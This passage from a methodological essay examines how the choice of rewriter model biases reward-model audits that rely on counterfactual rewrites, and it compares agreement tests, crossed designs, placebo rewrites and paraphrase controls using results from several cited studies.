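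Wang and colleagues define the effect as the difference between two rewrites, one with the attribute and one without. But few of the original answers had the attribute, so they used the original as the version without it. Their figures are therefore mostly single-rewrite estimates, which include the rewriter's full style bonus. Double rewriting could have removed some of that error. Without it, the audit depends on minimal edits and the choice of rewriters.

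### Averaging or requiring agreement

Let t again be the true effect of the attribute, and let bᵢ be the points that rewriter i's style adds. Each rewriter then gives an estimate of t + bᵢ, and pooling three of them gives

t + (b₁ + b₂ + b₃)/3

Suppose an attribute has no true effect, but one of three rewriters is related to the reward model and adds 0.30 points while the other two add nothing. The pooled estimate is 0.10, a third of the error from using the related rewriter alone. With enough data, it will still be statistically significant, because more pairs reduce the random noise but not this bias. A test that requires an effect with every rewriter would correctly reject the attribute.

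Wang and colleagues required an effect with at least two of the three rewriters, since one "might have made a mistake". They used a partial conjunction test, which works as follows:

1. For each rewriter, calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the attribute had no effect with that rewriter.
2. Put the three p-values in order and take the second smallest.
3. Double it.
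4. Multiply the result by 17 to allow for the number of candidates, and compare it with 0.01.

The test doubles the second-smallest p-value because it has to rule out the possibility that at most one rewriter produces a real effect. If exactly one does, the second-smallest p-value can fall below 0.005 only if at least one of the other two rewriters has a p-value that low by chance. Each has a 0.5% chance of this, so the overall chance is at most 1%. If none of the three produces a real effect, at least two must have p-values that low by chance, which is even less likely. A test that required all three rewriters to agree would use the largest p-value without doubling it.

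With a true effect of zero and plenty of data, the three approaches give these results:

| Points added by each rewriter's style | Pooled estimate | Two of three must agree | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.10, a false effect | Correctly rejected | Correctly rejected |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0 | 0.20, a false effect | Wrongly accepted | Correctly rejected |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, a false effect | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly accepted |

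Requiring rewriters to agree makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose a real effect has an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.01 with any one rewriter, and the three results are independent. All three reach it only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The two-of-three test, with its p-value doubled, detects the effect about 81% of the time, and pooling does so more than 99% of the time. To raise the all-three test to 80%, the auditor would need about 43% more pairs for each rewriter. These differences would be smaller in a real audit, because the rewriters edit the same answers and their results are correlated.

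These tests also establish only that an effect exists, not how large it is. If the true effect is 0.20 and three rewriters add biases of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, an attribute can pass every test even though the average of the three estimates is 0.35.

### How much the rewriter mattered

For the reward model alone, 13 of the 17 candidates passed the two-of-three test. The table lists the average change in score for some of them.

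| Attribute added | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 | Passed |
| Triple spaces between words | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Passed |
| Suggests seeing a mental health professional | 2.80 | 3.20 | 2.46 | Passed |
| Encourages gathering evidence for a conspiracy theory | 1.73 | 2.08 | −0.17 | Passed |
| Describes mistakes that get people caught | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.12 | Passed |
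| Offers a silent version of each TikTok idea | 3.06 | 2.01 | 0.01 | Passed |
| Claims to have run a search | 2.68 | 0.19 | 0.67 | Failed |
| Uses psychology vocabulary | 2.22 | 0.42 | 0.24 | Failed |
| Uses long bullet points for TikTok ideas | 6.37 | 0.27 | 0.99 | Failed |

Pooling can hide that an effect comes mostly from one rewriter. The pooled effect for long bullet points is 2.54, the second largest of the 17, but nearly all of it comes from GPT-5 mini. An auditor who used only GPT-5 mini would have reported long bullet points as by far the strongest bias. Judging by the published confidence intervals, a pooled test at the same threshold would have accepted all three attributes that failed in the table.

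The two-of-three rule also let through three attributes that had no positive effect, or almost none, in Grok's rewrites. If Wang and colleagues had required all three rewriters to agree, the published intervals suggest that only eight candidates, instead of 13, would have passed for the reward model. At least four of the ten confirmed biases would have dropped out.

Rewriters can disagree for reasons other than style. One may apply the attribute more strongly than another. For example, GPT-5 mini may have made the bullet points much longer than Claude and Grok did, in which case 6.37 could be a fair estimate for very long bullet points. Only 77% of the rewrites meant to have long bullet points had them, compared with over 90% for every other attribute, which is some evidence that the rewriters applied this one unevenly. Rewriters also choose different content. Encouraging someone to document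 their observations can read as sensible caution or as support for the conspiracy theory, and the reward model may score the two differently.

The rewriters agreed closely on the three attributes, out of 17, that specify the exact change ("Hope this helps!", triple spaces, and an opening sentence about being an objective AI). The gap between the highest and lowest estimates averages 0.17 points for these three and 1.70 for the other 14. Some of that larger gap is random error, but the margins of error on the individual estimates are mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, too small to account for the largest gaps. The choice of rewriter seems to matter most when the rewriter has to write new sentences, which is also when it has the most room for its own style.

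Wang and colleagues' checks on rewrite quality didn't pick up these differences. GPT-5 mini graded a sample of pairs from each rewriter, including its own, on whether only the target attribute had changed. It gave more than 95% of each rewriter's pairs nine or ten out of ten. In another test, a language model guessed the target attribute from pairs of texts, and 93% of its guesses were essentially right. That shows the attribute was usually the most noticeable change, but a smaller change in style could still have affected the reward model's score.

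The researchers also compared the distributions of score changes between rewriters for four attributes. They found no detectable difference for triple spaces, the opening sentence about objectivity or an invented quotation from an official. For claims that the assistant "continuously learns", the distributions differed between every pair of rewriters, although the averages were fairly close (0.84, 0.95 and 0.57).

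### Claude's verdicts on Claude's rewrites

None of the three rewriters is from the same family as the Llama-based reward model. But the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from the same family as one of the rewriters, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the published win rates give a rough test of whether a judge favors rewrites from its own family.

Averaged over the 17 attributes, the judge chose the version with the attribute 36% of the time when Haiku had written it, compared with 30% for GPT-5 mini and 24% for Grok. Haiku had the highest rate for 11 attributes and tied for the highest on two others. The gap was largest for "describing mistakes that get people caught", where the rates were 57% for Haiku, 23% for GPT-5 mini and 21% for Grok.

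Same-family preference would produce this pattern, but so would better writing. Haiku may have added the unwanted material more tactfully, or added less of it. Results from only one judge can't separate these explanations. Having a GPT or Gemini judge compare the same pairs would help, since Haiku's advantage should shrink if it came from sharing a family with the original judge.

Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias only if the judge disfavors it, so a judge that is lenient towards one rewriter could make an auditor miss a bias. The two-of-three rule prevented that here. The judge slightly favored Haiku's versions of the advice on getting caught but clearly disfavored the other two rewriters' versions, so the attribute still passed.

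### What the rewriters can have in common

Each rewriter's style bonus can be split into a part c that all rewriters share and a part dᵢ of its own. The pooled estimate from k rewriters is then

t + c + (d₁ + … + dₖ)/k

Adding rewriters shrinks the last term if their individual habits are unrelated, but it does not reduce c. If shared habits such as longer words and extra commas are worth 0.20 points, estimates from a hundred rewriters will agree with one another but still overstate the effect by 0.20. Van Nuenen's results suggest that c may well be the larger part of the error. Minimal edits should reduce c.

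Rewriters can also share an off-target change unrelated to style. Several original answers that Wang and colleagues publish are bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." A rewriter told to suggest a mental health professional adds a sentence, which makes the answer longer and more considerate. The reward model gave such rewrites 2.46 to 3.20 more points with all three rewriters, but it might have done the same for almost any polite second sentence. Agreement between rewriters can't rule this out. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length to the same refusals would be a better test.

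Choosing rewriters from different companies is a good way to avoid shared weights, though a single rewriter from an unrelated family would do that too. Shared training data is harder to avoid. The Skywork reward model came out in July 2025, before any of the three rewriters, so its preference data can't contain their responses. But it could contain responses from older OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models, and the reward model could have learned from these to favour habits of all three families. The effect may be small, because in Li and colleagues' experiments with judges, the preference was much weaker for an older series of the same family.

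Three rewriters are also a small sample of those an auditor might have used. Triple spaces and encouragement to gather evidence have nearly the same pooled effect, 1.16 and 1.21. But if we treat the three rewriters as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect over all rewriters is 0.81 to 1.50 for triple spaces and −1.8 to 4.2 for encouragement to gather evidence. Auditors normally report much narrower pooled intervals, which account for the choice of prompts and responses but not the choice of rewriters.

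Because the search used only GPT-5 mini, each round favoured candidates that raised the score more in that model's rewrites. In the final test, the 17 candidates raised the score by an average of 2.03 points with GPT-5 mini, 1.31 with Claude and 0.80 with Grok, and GPT-5 mini had the highest estimate for 12 of them. GPT-5 mini may make stronger edits, but selecting candidates based on its rewrites would produce the same pattern. Testing on new prompts protects against candidates that did well by chance on earlier prompts, but not against an advantage that comes from the rewriter.

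The later tests with three rewriters removed some of these candidates, but they couldn't recover attributes that the search had dropped for having an effect only in Claude's or Grok's rewrites. Affirming that vigilance shows "responsible skepticism" was at some risk of being dropped this way, because it raised the score by 1.05 points with Claude but only 0.24 with GPT-5 mini. Assigning each response in the search to one of the three rewriters at random would reduce the problem without requiring more rewrites.

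### One rewriter from outside the tested families

A cheaper alternative is to use one rewriter that is unrelated to any of the models being tested. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, which tests language models that choose between academic papers, products or job applicants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the weaker options and rewrote some of them to add a misleading feature, such as a false recommendation from a chief executive. The researchers then checked whether GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models still chose the best option. They did not test Claude because they wanted to avoid self-preference, which they call "self-enhancement bias".

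With this design, no tested model judges its own text, and all receive the same rewrites, which makes comparisons between them fairer. But we can't tell from the results how much they depend on Claude. If all the tested models favor Claude's phrasing, rewriting makes an option more attractive for reasons unrelated to the false recommendation. Tang and colleagues avoided this for some features by appending a fixed phrase, such as a claim that more than 10,000 people had bought the product last month. A fixed phrase adds no rewriter style, much like the attributes on which Wang and colleagues' rewriters agreed.

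For an audit of one reward model, a single held-out rewriter protects against shared weights about as well as three rewriters do, and it needs only a third as many rewrites. It doesn't protect against a preference learned from data, and it can't produce the kind of disagreement between rewriters that exposed the long bullet points.

### What other audits used

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with GPT-4o's rewrites. On average, the reward models preferred the version with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time. Testing four reward models shows that the result isn't peculiar to one of them, but it doesn't replace testing several rewriters, because all four scored the same GPT-4o text. GPT-4o was also one of the study's three LLM judges, though self-preference should have mattered little because GPT-4o had written both responses in every comparison.

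*RewardExplainer* trains a model to explain a reward model's choices. GPT-5.4 mini made the rewrites for training and GPT-5 mini those for evaluation. These are different models from one company, so the evaluation could miss explanations that hold only for OpenAI's style. The method has another safeguard, though. It adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and an explanation fully succeeds only if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. If the rewriter's style adds b points to either edit, the two changes in score are

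t + b when adding the feature, and −t + b when removing it

Adding and removing the feature both change the score in the expected direction only if the true effect t is larger than the absolute value of the style bonus b. With a true effect of 0.10 and a style bonus of 0.30, adding the feature would raise the score by 0.40, but removing it would also raise the score, by 0.20. Testing both directions can therefore catch even a bonus that all rewriters share, which a test of agreement between rewriters can't. It works less well if adding the feature brings in much more of the rewriter's style than removing it does.

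In the published results, adding a feature succeeded more often than removing it in 21 of 24 comparisons. A positive style bonus would produce that difference, but it would also appear if features are harder to remove cleanly than to add. The removals got slightly lower quality grades, which fits the second explanation.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tests whether a reward model favours answers that contain the keyword "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini wrote one answer with the keyword and one without it. The study's own reward model scored the answer with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time, while four outside reward models more often preferred the answer without it. GPT-4.1 mini wrote every answer, so its style alone can't explain why the reward models disagreed. Comparing reward models this way can help an auditor find what is unusual about one of them, but it can't reveal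 a preference they all share.

| Audit | Rewriter | Models that scored the text |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reward models built on Llama 3 |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reward models built on Gemma and Llama; GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude as judges |
| *RewardExplainer* | GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini | Reward models built on Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral |
| *Alignment Tampering* | GPT-4.1 mini, writing both answers from scratch | The study's own reward model and four others |
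| Fein and colleagues, for length | Llama 3.1 8B | Reward models built on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeBERTa |
| Tang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models choosing between options |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast | A reward model built on Llama 3.1; Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |

Four of the seven audits relied entirely on OpenAI's models, so similar findings from them are weaker confirmation than they seem. Only Fein and colleagues used a rewriter that shares weights with some of the reward models. None of the seven tested the same reward model on rewrites from both a related and an unrelated rewriter, which would show how much error the relationship adds.

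## How can the rewriter's share of an effect be measured?

An auditor can measure how much a family relationship between rewriter and reward model adds to an effect by having each reward model score rewrites from both a related and an unrelated rewriter. This comparison doesn't capture the effect of habits that all rewriters share, which requires a control, such as a rewrite that rephrases the response without changing the target attribute. Both designs are proposals, since no published study appears to have used either with reward models and counterfactual pairs. But researchers have estimated the effect of a family relationship on LLM judges, and their results show where such estimates can go wrong.

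### Crossing rewriters with reward models

In a crossed design, every reward model scores the rewrites of every rewriter. The smallest version has two of each, from the same two families. Suppose an auditor gets these estimates for the effect of one attribute (the numbers are invented):

| | Llama rewriter | Qwen rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based reward model | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-based reward model | 0.30 | 0.36 |

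With the Llama-based reward model, the effect is 0.10 larger for the Llama rewriter than for the Qwen rewriter. With the Qwen-based reward model, it is 0.06 larger for the Qwen rewriter. If the Llama rewriter only made stronger edits, its effect should be larger with both reward models. Half the sum of the two differences, 0.08, is the match term, the average amount that a shared family adds to the effect.

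In symbols, the effect for reward model m and rewriter r is

effect(m, r) = t + a(m) + b(r) + λ · match(m, r)

where match is 1 if the two belong to the same family and 0 otherwise, and λ is the match term. The term a(m) allows one reward model to value the attribute more than another does. The term b(r) allows one rewriter's edits to raise every reward model's score more than another's do. Subtracting across the rows of the table gives

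b(Llama) − b(Qwen) + λ = 0.10

b(Qwen) − b(Llama) + λ = 0.06

Adding these equations removes b and leaves 2λ = 0.16, so λ = 0.08. Subtracting them shows that the Llama rewriter's edits generally raise the reward by only 0.02 more than the Qwen rewriter's. The auditor needs all four cells to separate these effects. With only the Llama rewriter, the auditor would find a gap of 0.20 between the two reward models, but couldn't tell that 0.12 of it arises because the Llama-based model rewards the attribute more.

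The scores also need a common scale. If the Llama-based reward model's scores were spread ten times as widely, the effects in its row would be 5.0 and 4.0, and half the sum of the differences would be 0.53. Almost all of that figure would come from one reward model, and b would no longer cancel. To prevent this, the auditor can divide each reward model's effects by the standard deviation of its own scores. This standard deviation should be calculated across responses to the same prompt, since scores are comparable only within a prompt.

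Ideally, the reward models would differ only in their backbones, because if they were also trained on different preference data, the match term could reflect shared data as well as shared weights. The Skywork reward models built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 come close to this.

Rewriting accounts for most of the cost. Two rewriters produce 2,000 rewrites from 1,000 responses, regardless of how many reward models score them. If the standardised score changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the four cells are independent, a match term of 0.08 estimated from 1,000 responses has a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.11.

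### Separating a match from a strong writer

*Who Judges Matters* shows that a comparison within one judge can be badly misleading. The study used judges from four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements in total. No model judged its own answers, so when a judge and an answer came from the same family, they always came from different models.

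A judge's bias can be measured by how much more often it picks its own family's answers than other families' answers, but across the four families this measure was strongly correlated with the quality of the family's answers (0.95). By this measure, the Qwen judge, whose family gave the strongest answers, was strongly biased (0.160), and the Yi judge, whose family gave the weakest, was not biased at all (−0.004).

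Another measure comes from comparing different judges' decisions on the same answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons when the Qwen judge decided and 54.4% when the other judges did. Yi's answers won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others, so the difference was 7.6 percentage points for both families. It was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average over the four families was 6.7.

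This study didn't need a term like a(m), because each comparison has only one winner, so no judge can favor every competitor. But a reward model can give high scores to every response that has the attribute, so an audit has to take differences between reward models as well as between rewriters.

A regression can do the same job with larger tables. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) fitted one to 7,489 verdicts from *CAREBench*, a test of how chatbots handle child-safety risks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged responses from these same three models, Grok and Kimi. The regression had terms for each judge's strictness, each writer's failure rate and a match between judge and writer. A match lowered the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by about 30% (a coefficient of −0.350). A response with a 30% chance of that verdict from an unrelated judge would have about a 23% chance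 from a related one. The researchers saw no strong pattern when they compared failure rates judge by judge, so a simple comparison can miss an effect of this size. However, every match in this data was a model judging its own responses, so the term measures self-preference more than same-family preference.

An auditor should also check how large the match term can be when there is no real match. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* uses a similar baseline for self-preference, drawn from judgements that do not include the judge's own response. With this baseline, half of the re-examined self-preference results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments should have shown no bias or a negative one. In a crossed audit, the auditor could shuffle the family labels, for example by treating the Qwen rewriter as related to the Llama-based reward model, and recalculate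 λ.

The number of families limits what this check can prove. In *Who Judges Matters*, a permutation test on the prompts gave p = 0.0002, while a coarser test that shuffled family labels gave p = 0.038. The labels of four families can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the coarser test can't give a much smaller p-value however large the effect is. With two families, there are only two orderings. Adding prompts makes the estimate for the families tested more precise, but it doesn't show that other families would behave the same way.

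### Differences between families and attributes

A single match term averages over model families, which may differ. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts and rate one another's answers. After adjusting for human ratings, they found that Claude and GPT judges gave extra points to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers lower than the human ratings implied. If reward models vary as much, a match term estimated from Llama and Qwen is weak evidence about GPT.

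A two-by-two table can't separate the two families' terms. The 0.08 in the example could be 0.08 for each family, or 0.16 for Llama and nothing for Qwen. A rewriter from a third family would provide a baseline. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to check a toolkit that measures the personality of chatbots. As annotators, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether a chatbot's response or GPT-4o's showed a trait more strongly. They covered 40 traits and ten chatbots from the Gemini, Claude and GPT families. The scores run from −1 (the chatbot shows the trait less than GPT-4o) to 1 (it shows the trait more).

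Neither annotator is related to the GPT models, so the researchers used those models as the baseline. For bold and italics, the Claude annotator's results were on average 0.14 higher than the Gemini annotator's for the four Claude models, but 0.11 lower for the three GPT models. The researchers call the difference between these two gaps, 0.25, the family contrast. It removes any general tendency of one annotator to produce higher results than the other.

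In the earlier example, suppose a Mistral rewriter gives effects of 0.38 with the Llama-based reward model and 0.29 with the Qwen-based one. The baseline gap between the reward models is then 0.09. The gap grows to 0.20 with the Llama rewriter, so a match adds 0.11 for Llama, and shrinks to 0.04 with the Qwen rewriter, so a match adds 0.05 for Qwen. The average of the two is still 0.08.

This works only if neither reward model responds unusually to Mistral's edits. In *Feedback Forensics*, the two annotators differed by 0.60 on how casual one GPT model's language was, although neither annotator is related to that model. Findeis and colleagues also caution that they can't tell whether an annotator prefers its own model family or interprets a trait in a way that happens to suit that family's style. Using several baseline rewriters would make the result depend less on any one of them.

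Averaging over attributes can hide even more than averaging over families. Over all 40 traits, the family contrast averaged 0.025 in favour of Gemini and 0.016 in favour of Claude. But the contrast was positive for some traits and negative for others, and its average absolute values were 0.111 and 0.073. The largest single contrast was 0.54, for giving conclusions without full reasoning. An auditor should estimate the match term separately for each attribute, because a term near zero across a whole audit could conceal large errors in opposite directions.

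### When the related text is simply better

A Llama-based reward model might score Llama's rewrites highly because they are good. The crossed design, like the rank comparison by Malik and colleagues, removes only the effect of quality that all the reward models detect equally well.

The correction to the estimate of an attribute's effect is the same whichever explanation is right. If a rewriter makes an answer longer and also clearer, the points for clarity are not an effect of length, even if the answer deserves them. Which explanation is right matters when the auditor wants to claim that the reward model is at fault, or when its developers have to decide whether to train the preference away.

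To make that distinction, researchers compare a judge with some independent reference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison on 500 prompts, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B judged each other's answers and their own:

| Judge | Comparisons won by Qwen's answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 52.3% |
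| Llama | 50.0% |
| Reference judges | 54.5% |

The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers by 2.3 points more than the Llama judge did, which looks like self-preference on Qwen's part. But the reference judges rated Qwen's answers higher still. Taking them as correct, the Qwen judge undervalued its own answers by 2.2 points and the Llama judge overvalued its own by 4.5. A crossed comparison gives only the sum of these two biases, 2.3, and so can't show which judge is responsible. (Differences of this size are also small for 500 prompts.)

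The reference has to be good for this to work. On 100 prompts, human annotators agreed with the three reference judges 74% of the time. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used people as the reference from the start. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six criteria, such as helpfulness and completeness, and the regression was

judge's score = judge's leniency + β · human score + self term + family term + criterion term

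The coefficient β accounts for how closely a judge follows the human ratings. Those ratings were noisy, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that if the human scores miss real differences in quality, those differences can inflate the family term. The results were similar when they replaced the human scores with ratings from language models of other families.

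*Who Judges Matters* also used two human annotators, who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. They agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons. On the subset with complete data, adding their verdicts to the regression changed the family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. If better answers explained the preference, the coefficient should have fallen.

In an audit based on rewrites, subtracting reference scores can remove part of what the auditor is trying to measure. This happens if the reference judges like the dashes and long words that all rewriters add, because their scores then count that style as quality. Human reference scores have the same problem if the annotators like polished prose.

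Tasks with checkable answers avoid this. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses them to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference. The harmful kind persisted particularly on problems the judge got wrong. Larger judges and judges that reasoned before giving a verdict showed less of it. An auditor could use the same idea by having related and unrelated rewriters rephrase wrong solutions to maths problems without correcting them. If a reward model still gives the related rewriter's versions extra points, the reason can't be that they are correct, but it could be that they are clearer.

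Chen and colleagues found more direct evidence that style matters. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the reference judges. When they compared two base versions of Llama 3.1, the smaller model's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 with the attractive style. A plot of embeddings suggested that the rewriting had changed the meaning little. Some of the preference remained, as in the similar experiment by Li and colleagues.

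### Whether to adjust for likelihood

Familiarity may be one reason for a match effect, so an auditor might include in the regression how predictable each rewrite is to the reward model's backbone. *Who Judges Matters* did this for judges, using the log probabilities of the first 400 characters of each answer. The average per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, so a typical token was about twice as probable in the family's answers. The family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116 when likelihood was added to the regression. A match therefore raised an answer's odds by about 35% before the adjustment and 12% after it.

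The paper does not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Familiarity may be confused with clear writing, and coefficients in a logistic regression can change when a new variable is added, even if that variable is unrelated to the match. A better test would vary a text's predictability while keeping its quality fixed.

An auditor who wants to know the rewriter's whole share of an effect should not adjust for likelihood. If a shared model family raises the score through familiarity, that adjustment removes part of the error the auditor wants to measure. The adjusted figure can help identify the cause, but the auditor should use the unadjusted one to correct estimates.

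### A placebo rewrite

The match term λ is only part of the rewriter's share, because it doesn't change when polish raises all four cells of the crossed table equally. An auditor can measure the effect of that polish with a placebo rewrite, in which the rewriter rephrases the response without changing the target attribute. The auditor then records how much the score changes.

Suppose a response without lists scores 1.0, a placebo rewrite of it scores 1.3, and a rewrite with lists scores 1.5. The single-rewrite estimate for lists is 0.5. The placebo gained 0.3 from rewriting alone, which leaves 0.2 for the lists. The original's score cancels, so this is the difference between the two rewrites (1.5 − 1.3). If the original already had lists and the rewrite removed them, the rewriter's style would raise the score of the version without lists and make the estimate too low, so the auditor would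 add the 0.3 instead of subtracting it.

The placebo is most informative as part of a crossed design. The table continues the earlier example with invented placebo results, for originals that lacked the attribute:

| Reward model and rewriter | Effect of the attribute rewrite | Effect of the placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, Llama | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama-based, Qwen | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
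| Qwen-based, Llama | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-based, Qwen | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The placebo's match term is half of (0.07 + 0.05), or 0.06, so most of the original 0.08 appears even when the attribute doesn't change. The remaining 0.02 depends on the attribute. But the placebo raises the score by 0.17 on average, out of an average effect of 0.39, and most of that increase would occur with an unrelated rewriter too. An auditor who relied on the match term alone would greatly underestimate the problem.

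A placebo measures the combined effect of everything that rewriting changes, including corrected typos, better explanations, habits that all rewriters share and the rewriter's own style, but it can't separate them. Scoring the placebo rewrites with several reward models isolates the part that depends on whether the rewriter and reward model come from the same family. Starting from clean, well-written originals would reduce the part due to corrections.

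The result is also valid only if the placebo adds as much style as the real rewrite. "Rephrase this" allows more changes than "make this positive and change nothing else", so subtracting the placebo could remove too much. If the placebo instruction asks for almost no changes, the rewriter could return the original text, and subtracting the placebo would then remove too little. The auditor could compare how many words each kind of rewrite replaces and adjust the placebo instruction until the counts are similar. Even then, the two rewrites may differ in which words they replace.

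No single placebo suits every attribute, and length is harder to match because a placebo of the original length has none of the new sentences that a longer version has. Adding unrelated sentences, as suggested earlier for the refusals, would be a better control, but the reward model may penalise irrelevance, which would make the effect of length look too large.

Double rewriting assumes that a second pass by the rewriter doesn't itself change the average score. A second placebo pass, in which the rewriter rephrases its own rephrased text, would test this. If the score rises again, the double-rewrite estimate will be off by about the size of that second rise, at least for attributes that need a similar amount of rewording.

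## Can the rewriter's style be removed from the comparison?

An auditor can keep the rewriter's style out of the comparison completely if a script can make the edit, as with bold type. Changing an attribute such as sentiment requires new wording, and the available methods can then only reduce the difference in style between the two versions. Some of these methods also weaken the attribute. Developers can train a reward model to ignore paraphrasing, but the auditor would then be testing a different model.

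### Swapping a few words

If a model responds to characteristic words, replacing some of them might weaken the response. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this on LLM judges. Five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each choice. Each model then compared its own answers with other models' answers, in pairs where only one answer was correct. Mahbub and Feng focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, since choosing it couldn't reflect better quality.

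Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. After the swap, the judges picked the correct answer more often and were worse at identifying their own. Mahbub and Feng give exact figures for four additional judges:

| Judge | Picked the correct answer when its own was wrong | Identified its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
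| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The improvement is real but small. Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

The swaps could also have worked by making the answers worse. To check, Mahbub and Feng had the judges compare answers by two other models, and the same kind of swap changed the judges' choices much less. They also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the swap, with five people per answer, and detected no difference in quality.

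Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition, but the figures only partly support this. Mistral Small improved the most, although it rarely recognized its own answers to begin with. In a smaller test, another model restyled Llama 3.3 70B's faulty programs. When Llama compared them with correct programs by GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while its self-recognition stayed at about 14%. The percentages imply only about 22 cases, but the result suggests that wording can affect a verdict without self-recognition. That makes it more relevant to reward models, which are never asked who wrote a text.

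Even so, swapping two words would probably do little in an audit, because a rewrite of several hundred words contains many more of the rewriter's habits than a short explanation does. The swaps could also add noise. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) shows a leading Gemma-based reward model reversing its preference between two responses after only a few words are changed.

### Putting both versions in one style

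A more thorough approach is to give both versions the same style. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, though they had expected it to fall. They attribute the rise to the judge picking the answer it agrees with when the styles no longer differ.

An auditor wants some difference in content to remain, since the attribute should be the only thing that differs. The rise in self-preference is more worrying. If the judge added points for style to points for content, removing the advantage of its own style should have lowered its preference for its own answer. Perhaps content counted for more once the styles matched, or perhaps the paraphrase weakened the correct answer. The human quality check covered only the synonym swaps, so it can't rule out the second explanation. If the first is right and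 reward models behave the same way, an attribute would have a different effect in style-matched text than in ordinary text.

Using a third model to rewrite both answers gave better results. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 for the rewriting. With the "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 70B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 3.3 points to 1.4, and with the humorous style, Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) summarises the reduction as "a third to a half", but the published examples range from 30% to 61%.

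Putting both versions in a common style also corrects for habits that all rewriters share, which using several rewriters doesn't. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five language models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. Across products, films and academic papers, the models' extra preference for their own text averaged just 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). If reward models have similar preferences, most of the error in comparing a human original with its rewrite comes from the style that language models share. Paraphrasing both versions would give them both that style.

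But the paraphrase may also weaken the attribute. Suppose the original lacks the attribute, and the rewriter adds an attribute worth t points and style worth b. A third model then paraphrases both versions. It keeps a share m of the attribute's effect and a share k of the first rewriter's style, and adds n points of its own style to each version. If the original scores s apart from these changes, the difference is

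(s + n + m·t + k·b) − (s + n) = m·t + k·b

With a true effect of 0.20 and a style bonus of 0.30, the estimate without the paraphrase is 0.50. If the third model's paraphrase keeps 90% of the attribute's effect and a third of the style bonus, the estimate falls to 0.28. If it keeps only half of the attribute's effect and the same third of the style bonus, the estimate is 0.20. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, because half of the estimate still comes from style. An auditor can't assume that paraphrasing removes all of the style bonus, because identifiable traces of a source model's style often survive it.

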